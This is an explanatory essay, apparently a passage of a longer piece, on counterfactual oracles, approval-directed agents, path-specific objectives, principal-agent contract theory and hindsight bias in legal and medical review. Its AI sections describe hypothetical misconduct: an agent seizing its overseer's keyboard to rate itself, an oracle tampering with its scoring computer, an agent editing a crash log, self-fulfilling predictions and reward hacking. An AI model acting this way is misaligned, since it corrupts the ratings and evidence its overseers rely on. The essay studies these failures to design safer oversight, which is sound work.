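The oracle's score depends completely on the outcome, but the oracle can't raise its score by using its answer to change the outcome, because a scored answer never reaches anyone who could act on it. Scoring an agent on observed results creates an outcome incentive only if the agent's output can affect those results.

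Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. Each company earns a fixed profit if nobody reads the prediction about it. If investors read the prediction, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted amount. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, the oracle learns to predict 6. When people read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on answers that people read could instead predict 10.5, which would come true when people read it, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

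The counterfactual oracle avoids this self-fulfilling prophecy, but it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the answer can be wrong when somebody does. This hardly matters for a question such as how much rain will fall, because reading the answer doesn't change the rainfall. For warnings, it can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. If an oracle predicts how many people a flood would kill if nobody read the forecast, officials can read it and evacuate the valley.

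The method is much less suitable for advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens. Asking the oracle to invent a treatment is harder still, because if nobody reads the answer, nobody will try the treatment and there will be no result to score.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer about a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world, since people ask questions in order to act on the answers. But asking for a prediction that stays true once people have read it can leave the oracle with several answers to choose from. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Because investors will react to the answer, any of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 might be correct if announced, so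 an oracle that picks one partly decides what happens to the company.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed mathematical rule, which leaves the oracle no choice about what to report. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the self-fulfilling prediction that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5, provided that investors react to a range as they would to some number inside it. The oracle no longer steers the result, but its answer is less precise.

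Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design allows the answer to have effects but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that developers believe are safe. For example, it might recommend one of several research projects. Developers could fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This method rewards useful advice, but it brings back the outcome incentive, and the oracle can't suggest a project that isn't on the list.

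### Erasures in practice

If developers erase 1% of answers, the oracle gets one training example for every 100 questions. It also has to wait for the results, so it can't learn from a question about profits in ten years until those ten years have passed. People can't get around an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen after they read the second answer.

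*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes erasing answers only in the model that the agent uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. The agent works out the best answer as if nobody would read it, and people then read it. The answer's quality depends on how well the model describes a world in which nobody reads it.

Separate oracles can also undermine each other's training. A commenter on the essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that when one group erases its oracle's answer, people may still read answers from other groups' oracles. Suppose two oracles predict the same company's profit, and investors react to either prediction as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. Whenever one oracle's answer is erased, investors read the other's, so each oracle learns to predict 4.2 (0.7 × 6) plus 0.6 times the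 other's prediction. Both end up predicting 10.5. Neither oracle influences the outcomes it learns from, but together they produce the self-fulfilling prophecy that the design was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the groups would have to erase their answers at the same time.

The researcher Alex Turner raised a different objection in the same discussion, that a capable oracle might tamper with the physical computer that calculates its score. The essay's author thought this much less likely if the answer stayed in protected memory and the calculation was very simple. But an oracle whose goal is accurate answers and one whose goal is a high computed score behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so training may produce either.

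Some later proposals don't use erasures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without pursuing goals. People could ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence. But if the imagined situation contradicts its training data, almost any probability might seem valid. A second copy would therefore check whether showing people the answer could cause harm.

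Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects never influence its training, which uses a fixed set of data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the system for preparing the data so far exists only as a list of requirements. The predictor also can't learn from how people fared after taking its advice, which is the evidence that hindsight approval provides.

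### Predicting what Hugh would say

In Christiano's original proposal, Hugh rates few actions or none, and Arthur acts on the ratings it predicts. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a similar arrangement. Before each action, the system has a very small chance of consulting a person. Otherwise it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. An agent that books restaurant tables might consult a person on one click in a thousand.

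Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the decisions to rate should be chosen at random, after the agent has made them. If the agent can't predict which ones will be chosen, the rated decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behavior on them is evidence of good behavior on the others.

*Approval directed agents* compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its total future reward. AIXI would have a reason to manipulate whoever enters its rewards. Arthur picks the action that Hugh would rate highest "if Hugh says anything at all", so it gains nothing by making Hugh more likely to give a rating.

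Christiano noted that Hugh's later rating depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's prediction of the rating depends partly on its prediction of its own behavior. Suppose Arthur could seize the keyboard Hugh uses to enter ratings. If Arthur expects that it would then give the seizure a perfect score, seizing the keyboard has the highest predicted rating, so Arthur seizes it and enters that score. Dividing the plan into small actions helps, because Hugh can give the early ones bad ratings while he still has the keyboard.

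A predicted rating can be either ex ante or hindsight approval. Suppose Hugh rates only one click in a thousand, chosen at random, but always waits to see whether the diners got their table. Arthur will choose every click, including the 999 that Hugh never rates, by forecasting how the evening will go. Rating fewer clicks reduces Hugh's work but doesn't change what he rewards.

The method also makes the agent less safe while it is learning. If Hugh rates a random 1% of actions after the agent has chosen them, about 99 harmful actions will go unrated for each one he rates. This may be acceptable for bad restaurant bookings, but not for actions that nobody can undo. Ratings are also scarce. As Christiano acknowledged, there is far less data about whether a particular user approves of actions than about what those actions lead to.

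### Ignoring effects that run through chosen variables

Designers may want an agent to ignore some of its effects, such as a recommender system's influence on its users' tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls people's tastes a delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for.

Let Z be the delicate state. It becomes Z(a) if the agent takes action a, and Z(ā) if it takes some default action ā. An ordinary agent maximizes the first of these values, and an agent with a path-specific objective maximizes the second:

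Ordinary value = U(a, Z(a))

Path-specific value = U(a, Z(ā))

The agent gets credit for all the effects of its action except those that run through Z. Designers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or assuming Z stays as it is.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and gets 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent has to evaluate its plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them and taking the short way is then worth 0, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way, because it isn't using the person's position as a means to an end. It also won't necessarily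 help them out of the river.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier ideas, including decoupled approval, fit this pattern. In decoupled approval, the delicate state is the mechanism that produces the rating, and the default action is a second action sampled from the agent's own policy.

Another test of the method used a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed this change but didn't stop it, and the recommendations lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones did so faster because they kept showing users the same topics. Removing a control incentive prevents deliberate manipulation, but a harmful side effect can remain. For instance, the most interesting videos for some users might also be the ones that radicalize them.

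Designers also have to know what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, designers can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. Someone also has to make the moral decision about which parts of the world are delicate.

Another method, shielding, monitors an agent's policy and replaces unsafe behavior with a safe alternative. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) compared it with path-specific objectives and found that both prevented deception, but shielding tended to earn more reward. Shielding requires a monitor that recognizes deception, whereas using a path-specific objective requires knowing which causal paths encourage deception.

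An agent with a path-specific objective gets no credit for good effects that it produces by changing the delicate state. For example, if the designers of an AI health adviser treat patients' beliefs as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for persuading a smoker that quitting is worthwhile.

The same problem arises with the payment software whose overseer sees only a crash log. If designers treat the log as delicate, the agent can't gain by deleting errors. But the overseer also learns about real repairs only through the log, so the agent can't gain by fixing the software either. Designers could instead ignore only the agent's direct effects on the log and still count changes that come from the software working better, but they would have to work out what the log would have shown if the agent had left it alone.

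## When do employers pay for actions, and when for results?

Employers can pay people for their actions or for the results. A restaurant usually pays its cooks by the hour, while a publisher pays a novelist for each copy sold. Economists call the first an input-based contract and the second an output-based contract. Principal-agent theory, which compares the two, also covers lawyers serving clients and doctors treating patients. Much of it starts from the idea that people dislike effort and risk. An employer who can see effort can pay a fixed wage for it, but one who sees only results has to let luck affect the worker's pay.

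### The price of risk

In a simple version of the theory, a worker chooses an effort level e, and their output is

x = e + ε

where ε is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Effort costs the worker c·e²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The employer can't see e, and offers a fixed payment f plus a share b of the output.

The worker values uncertain pay at its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures how much they dislike risk. The variance of their pay is b²σ², so the job is worth

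f + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2

to them. This is highest when e = b/c, because the pay for one more unit of effort then equals its cost. A larger share therefore produces more effort, but also exposes the worker to more luck. The employer has to compensate them for both through f, or they will work elsewhere. So the best share for the employer is the one that maximizes the total value of the job, which is output minus the costs of effort and risk:

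b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

With r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the worker should get half of the output. The table compares this with other contracts.

| Contract | Effort and average output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay, effort unseen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the output | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
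| All of the output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat wage for an observed effort of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An employer who can see effort pays a flat wage of at least 0.5 if the worker puts in an effort of 1. The worker then bears no risk, and the job is worth twice as much as under the best output-based contract. A supervisor who could observe effort would be worth hiring for anything less than 0.25.

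If the worker doesn't mind risk, r is 0 and the formula gives them all of the output. They then pay the employer a fixed fee for the job, as a shopkeeper pays rent, and the total value is 0.5 without any supervision. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists two other cases in which the employer gains nothing by seeing the worker's effort. In the first, luck plays no part. In the second, some results would be impossible if the worker had tried hard enough, so the employer can safely punish those results severely.

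Holmström also cautions against assuming that pay rises linearly with output, because that assumption can hide important trade-offs. His own early work allowed contracts of any form.

### Which evidence belongs in the contract

Most employers see something of what their workers do, such as timesheets or customers' complaints. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when they should use such evidence. His answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that a signal belongs in the contract if and only if it provides information about the worker's effort that the output doesn't already provide. A signal y adds nothing if the joint probability of x and y can be written as

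p(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

because effort then affects y only through x. In any other case the employer should use y, however noisy it is.

For example, suppose that locking the windows makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence that the customer left the windows unlocked, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The best insurance policy therefore makes the customer pay a fixed amount after any burglary and covers the rest, however large.

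A signal can also help by measuring luck. If a salesperson's rival has a bad month too, the economy may be the cause. Suppose comparing the two removes half the variance in the earlier example, reducing σ² to 0.25. The best share then rises to two-thirds, and the total value of the job rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. Holmström warns that such comparisons may lead colleagues to stop helping one another, and that an oil company that removes the effect of oil prices from its executives' pay may distort their investment decisions.

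Under this principle, whether to pay for actions or results depends on how well the employer can see effort. An employer who sees it perfectly learns nothing more about it from the result, so pay should ignore the result. When the employer can't see effort well, the result becomes useful evidence, even if it arrives late. Holmström therefore thinks it was a mistake to let executives sell their stock options so quickly in the 1990s.

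The theory also has the odd consequence that the contract must cut a worker's pay for results the employer knows were bad luck. The employer knows this because they designed the contract so that the worker would choose to work hard. The pay cut is still needed because a worker who expected forgiveness would have no reason to try.

In an example from Holmström's 1979 paper, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the employer sees the effort, the repairman gets a flat 1/4 and the machine runs for an average time of 1. If the employer sees only the running time x, the best pay is (1/4 + x/2)², which is 1/16 when the machine breaks down immediately. The repairman then puts in half as much effort, and the average running time falls to 1/2.

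*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in this field. But it covers only how an employer can find out whether somebody worked hard, assuming the employer knows what they should have been working on.

### When the worker knows more than the employer

According to the formula, employers should pay less for results when results depend more on luck. But Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, points out that real jobs tend to have stronger incentives where there is more uncertainty. He argues that this is because uncertainty also affects who makes the decisions. In a predictable job, the employer knows what needs doing, assigns the tasks and checks that the worker does them. Prendergast argues that when employers don't know how workers should spend their time, they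 let the workers decide and pay for output so that the workers use this freedom well.

In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González report a laboratory experiment that supports part of the older theory. When output was noisier, people playing employers raised fixed pay and cut performance pay. But the people playing workers then produced substantially more despite their weaker incentives, which the formula can't explain.

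What the worker knows affects whether an employer should pay for actions or results, even if the worker dislikes risk. Suppose a fruit grower hires someone to treat diseased trees. Half need spraying and half need pruning, but only the worker can tell which. The right treatment saves ten crates of fruit per tree and the wrong one saves four. If the grower pays for each tree sprayed, the worker sprays them all and saves an average of seven crates per tree.

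Now suppose the grower pays by the hour instead, and the worker values the extra effort of pruning a tree at 0.6 crates, so the worker still has a reason to spray every tree. But pruning the right trees saves six more crates per tree, so a share of just over a tenth of the fruit makes pruning them worthwhile for the worker. The grower can pay the rest as an hourly wage, which protects the worker from most of the risk of bad weather.

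*Specific knowledge and performance measurement* (Raith, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion in a general model. Paying for inputs minimizes the worker's risk, but paying for output is the only way to encourage them to use what they know efficiently, so the best contract usually pays for both. A worker who can tell which trees to prune is in the same position as an agent that knows an unfamiliar software repair will work.

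### When the measure is wrong

In all these examples, the employer measures the thing they want. Luck makes the measure noisy, but the worker can't raise it without doing something useful. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, drops the assumption that employers measure what they want and finds that contracts generally fail to provide ideal incentives, even for workers who don't mind risk.

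Take a salesperson who can spend effort e₁ on real sales and e₂ on recording orders that customers will later cancel. The employer values only e₁ but measures

m = e₁ + g·e₂

where g is how much a unit of padding raises the measure. Effort costs (e₁² + e₂²)/2. With a share b of the measure, the salesperson chooses e₁ = b and e₂ = g·b. The total value of the job is then b − b²(1 + g²)/2, which is highest when

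b = 1/(1 + g²)

If padding raises the measure as easily as selling does, g is 1 and the best share is a half. The job is then worth 0.25, compared with 0.5 if padding were impossible. If padding is three times as effective as selling, the best share is a tenth and the job is worth 0.05. Risk doesn't cause this loss, so hiring a worker who doesn't mind risk won't help. Economists call this padding "gaming", and it is the same problem as reward hacking.

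Holmström cites the US bank Wells Fargo, where powerful but badly aimed bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can do great harm, and that sometimes firms should not pay for performance at all.

A measure can also be accurate but cover only part of the job. People will usually do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Suppose a shop assistant will work eight hours and doesn't mind how they divide them between selling and looking after the stock. Both tasks are necessary, so the shop's profit is the hours spent selling multiplied by the hours spent on the stock. With a fixed wage, the owner can ask for four hours of each, for a profit of 16. With even a small commission on sales, the assistant sells for all eight hours and the profit is zero, because nobody has looked after the stock.

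Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used this kind of problem to explain why so many jobs pay fixed wages, even when employers have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their explanation assumes that the tasks compete for the worker's time. If doing one made the other easier, the commission would improve both. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025), in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, note that there is still little evidence on whether tasks more often compete or make each other easier. They propose a way to test this in jobs where the rate of pay changes at certain levels of performance, and apply it to doctors.

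Employees can still game an evaluation when their employer judges their plans ex ante instead of their results. Before becoming an economist, Holmström worked for Ahlstrom, a large Finnish company that wanted a mathematical model to decide which factories should get money for investment. The model relied on data from the same factories it was meant to judge, and their staff wanted to know what numbers to give him to get enough money for their own plans. He came to doubt the data and recommended dropping the project.

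### Why watching an expert can make advice worse

More information about workers' actions lets an employer reduce the workers' risk, but Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that it can also make an expert's decisions worse. He considers experts who want to appear able, and distinguishes between seeing what an expert does and seeing the results.

For example, a client hires a consultant to choose between a familiar plan and an unusual one. The familiar plan is right 70% of the time. Half of all consultants are able and always identify the right plan, while the others identify it 80% of the time. If they all report what they find, their advice is right 90% of the time.

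But suppose the client sees only the recommendation. Able consultants would recommend the familiar plan 70% of the time, and the others 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A consultant who recommends it therefore looks slightly better than average, with a 53% chance of being able. One who recommends the unusual plan has only a 44% chance. Anyone who cares about their reputation will recommend the familiar plan, whatever they found. Their advice is then right only 70% of the time, and the client can't tell who is able.

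If the client later learns which plan was right, a correct recommendation raises the estimate to 56%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. Even a less able consultant whose research favors the unusual plan has a 63% chance of being right, so they again do best to recommend it honestly.

*The wrong kind of transparency* describes two harms from such conformity. The expert ignores useful private information, and the employer finds it harder to judge the expert's ability. Seeing actions doesn't always cause these harms, and Prat identifies the exact condition on the expert's information under which it does. He also finds that seeing actions is more useful to an employer who can see their consequences as well.

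This is the strongest argument in economics against ex ante judgment, because an overseer who rates an action before its outcome is in the same position as the client in the harmful case, who sees the action but not its result. Christiano wanted an agent to keep to actions whose purpose its overseer can understand. In Prat's model, a similar restraint wastes what the expert knows. The argument is weaker if experts can show their evidence. A consultant who can take the client through the figures can justify an unusual recommendation without relying on it to look clever. The argument applies most to knowledge that an expert can't explain, such as a doctor's sense that something is wrong with a patient.

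Seeing consequences can also do harm. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that earlier work found otherwise only because of its assumptions about how much harm mistakes do. An expert who expects the client to learn the truth will choose whatever is most likely to prove right, even when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Arthur crosses the bridge for the same reason in Christiano's example, and the remedy in both cases is to judge mistakes by how much harm they do.

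### Paying for maternity care in India

Few field experiments have compared the two kinds of contract directly. Donato, Mohanan and colleagues did so in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, a study of private maternity providers in rural Karnataka, India. According to *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, 135 providers took part in 2013 and 2014. The researchers assigned 38 to input contracts, 53 to output contracts and 44 to a comparison group without incentives. All 135 providers received guidelines on good maternity care from the World Health Organization and the Indian government.

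The input contracts paid providers for giving more of the recommended care than a set baseline in five areas, from pregnancy to newborn care. The output contracts paid them for reducing three major causes of maternal death below a baseline: heavy bleeding after birth, sepsis, and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. The output contracts also included a bonus if no newborn died. Providers could earn up to about $2,700, or just over 15% of a specialist's salary. The researchers included all the major inputs or outputs in each contract to discourage providers from neglecting unrewarded tasks.

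About a year later, the researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 mothers.

| Result | Input contracts | Output contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the rate of heavy bleeding | 8.4 percentage points (23%) | 7.4 percentage points (20%) |
| Average payment per provider | $252 | $1,033 |

Both contracts reduced heavy bleeding by about the same amount, partly because both groups of providers used more medicines to prevent it. Neither contract affected sepsis or pre-eclampsia. Newborn deaths didn't fall either, despite the bonus. Providers generally thought these deaths depended more on care at home, and those with output contracts may have concentrated on bleeding because they thought they could reduce it.

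The input contracts cost about $30 per provider for each percentage point of improvement, and the output contracts about $140. The researchers chose the payment formulas, and different formulas would have cost different amounts, so the gap doesn't mean that providers demanded four times as much to accept the risk. It does suggest that paying for inputs is good value when people already know which inputs work, as they do for bleeding after birth.

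Skill made little difference under the input contracts. J-PAL reports that under the output contracts, bleeding fell by 11 percentage points more among patients of providers with advanced training than among patients of less qualified ones. The better-trained providers also seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care. Raith's model would predict this, because only an output contract rewards somebody for knowing more than the guidelines. But Donato and colleagues write more cautiously in the published article that these providers "may have performed better", and splitting 53 providers by training leaves small groups.

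Personality seemed to matter too. Output contracts reduced bleeding by 13.3 percentage points among less conscientious providers, who usually do worse, but had no effect among more conscientious ones.

Accounts of the trial also disagree. 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs, reports that input contracts reduced bleeding by 28% and that output contracts had no such effect. The published article and J-PAL's summary report similar reductions under the two kinds of contract, so their version is better supported. All three accounts agree that paying for inputs reduced bleeding.

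In another Indian experiment, results-based pay did better than a bonus that didn't depend on performance. Singh and Masters (2017), in *Impact of caregiver incentives on child health*, studied workers at 160 government childcare centers serving more than 4,000 children. Paying workers according to the children's nutrition reduced the share of underweight children by about 5 percentage points over three months. Fixed bonuses cost less but had smaller and less certain effects, especially for children close to the official thresholds for malnutrition. Neither group earned more for specific actions, so the study doesn't show how well an input contract would have worked.

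### From workers to trained agents

The first argument for paying for actions hardly applies to an AI agent in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward regardless of risk, so r = 0, and Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a worker who doesn't mind risk. A developer also doesn't have to compensate the agent for bad luck or persuade it to take the job. Luck still slows training, because it takes more examples to tell a good action from a lucky one.

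The argument from bad measures does carry over, because Baker's result doesn't depend on risk. The loan experiment resembles the shop that pays a commission on sales. Accuracy is the rewarded task, and ignoring nationality is the neglected one.

But weakening the incentive, the usual remedy for a bad measure, works less easily with an AI agent. If an employer cuts the salesperson's share from a half to a tenth, the salesperson will put less effort into padding. If a developer divides every reward by five, the ranking of the agent's actions stays the same, and so does the best way to cheat. Smaller rewards help only if something else counts against cheating. For example, developers often penalize an agent for departing too far from its original behavior, and this penalty can discourage cheating as the salesperson's dislike of effort discourages padding.

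Prat's experts conform to protect their careers. A trained agent has no career to protect, but training it on ex ante approval discourages unusual actions more directly. Showing the overseer the consequences is a less reliable remedy for an agent than for a consultant, who can't change what the client later learns. An agent that can edit the crash log can change what the overseer learns.

Raith's case for combining the two kinds of pay has a similar weakness. Paying the worker a tenth of the fruit was enough to make them use their knowledge, and this helped the grower because fruit was what the grower wanted. When pay depends on a faulty measure, even a small share can reward using the wrong knowledge, as it did with the slanted loan summaries.

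## How do courts and medical reviewers judge decisions whose results are known?

Juries and panels of doctors usually know that a decision ended badly before they judge it, because people rarely sue unless something has gone wrong. Legal standards mostly require them to judge the decision as though they didn't know the outcome, but experiments suggest that people find this very hard.

### What was reasonable at the time

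Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by being careless. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. A court decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the defendant did with the standard of care, which is how a reasonable or competent person would have acted given what they could have known at the time.

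American courts and textbooks often describe reasonable care with a formula from Learned Hand, a US judge, in a 1947 case. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a shop could spend $100 to make its front steps less slippery. A fall would cost a customer $10,000, and the chance of one is 0.5%. The average loss is 0.005 × $10,000 = $50, which is less than the cost of the work, so skipping it is reasonable. Then a customer falls. A juror who knows about the fall might put the chance at 3%. The average loss would then be $300, and the same decision would be negligent. The juror would reach that verdict with any estimate above 1%.

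The law uses the earlier probability of harm partly because nobody can act on information that doesn't exist yet. Another reason is economic. If defendants pay only when they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the average harm it prevents, they have a reason to take only the precautions that are worth their cost. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that this works only if courts don't keep making the same error. If jurors consistently overestimate the earlier risk, people will spend too much on safety.

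### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how likely it looked beforehand. Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group didn't know what had happened. Four other groups each read an added sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read a false ending.

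Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, compared with 57% among students who read that the British had won. Students who read that the Gurkas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, and in every one, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students considered important. For example, those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

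These higher estimates may be reasonable, since an event happening is some evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. Another 94 students tried to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

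Jurors have to do much the same thing. On average, being told an ending roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. Doubling the odds of a fall on the shop's steps would raise the juror's 0.5% to just under 1%, and the shop would narrowly win. The largest effect in the study multiplied the odds by 3.5, which would raise the 0.5% to 1.7% and make the shop liable. This is only a rough guide, because all of Fischhoff's outcomes seemed much more likely than 0.5% even before the ending was known. But it suggests that hindsight bias can easily decide a close case, though it may make no difference to a clear one.

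Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and others reproduced the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people, but Seda and others failed to reproduce Fischhoff's result in 2025 and concluded that it may not replicate well. The general effect has support beyond this design. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found it in surgeons, other physicians making a diagnosis, and voters predicting elections.

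### Outcome bias

A juror could correctly put the chance of a fall at 0.5% and still think the shop was careless because the customer was badly hurt. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result was due to chance. Hindsight bias instead changes the probability the juror uses in the Hand formula.

Baron and Hershey (1988) separated the two in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling people the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of thinking behind this and similar decisions, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for clearly correct.

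Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one ending, whereas the original students had rated the same decision with both endings, at different points in a long questionnaire.

| Study and decision-maker | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if the patient died or it failed |
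|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles, because people might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the safe $200, they rated the choice higher if he learned that the gamble would have lost.

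In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, but less sense after a red card. Students still trusted the classmate more after two wins, when the first card was red, than after two losses. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

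People don't seem to notice when outcomes affect how they rate decisions. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should affect these ratings. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they hadn't taken outcomes into account, but all four had.

In the larger replication, by contrast, most participants thought the outcome should count, and only 44 said it probably or definitely shouldn't. An overseer may therefore need to be persuaded that luck is irrelevant before anyone can help them ignore it. However, participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. Even the 44 rated successes higher than failures, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning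 the outcome, so the results don't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

### Expert reviewers and mock jurors

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had led to a temporary or permanent injury, and wrote a second version of each that differed only in how long the injury lasted. They then asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the study's purpose, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

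When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This may not all be bias. A 2011 summary of the study by AHRQ, a US government health agency, describes the material as standardized case abstracts. Abstracts omit details, so a reviewer might reasonably suspect that a permanent injury reflects a slow response that the abstract doesn't mention. That explanation can't apply to the roulette wheel, but the anesthesiologists' ratings are closer to those in a real review, where the record is also incomplete.

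Kamin and Rachlinski tested the juror's task more directly. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. Boats don't use the river in winter, but ice or debris can jam under the bridge and cause a flood. Hiring an operator who could raise the bridge in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year.

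Some students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Of these 25 students, 6 (24%) chose to hire and 19 chose not to. Others acted as jurors and learned that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter. The judge told them to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision. Of these 26 students, 15 (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring the operator.

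The study has some weaknesses. The students decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case, and nobody told the students that the bakery had the burden of proof. A trial may also make people want to blame someone. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the jurors gave higher probabilities as well as harsher verdicts. But jurors who found the city liable gave almost the same average probability as committee members who hired the operator (18% and 16%). Some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match it.

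### Can people learn to ignore the result?

Kamin and Rachlinski tried a remedy on a third group of jurors. The judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The defense attorney also asked them to imagine that no flood had happened. The remedy made no detectable difference, and 14 of 25 jurors (56%) still found the city liable.

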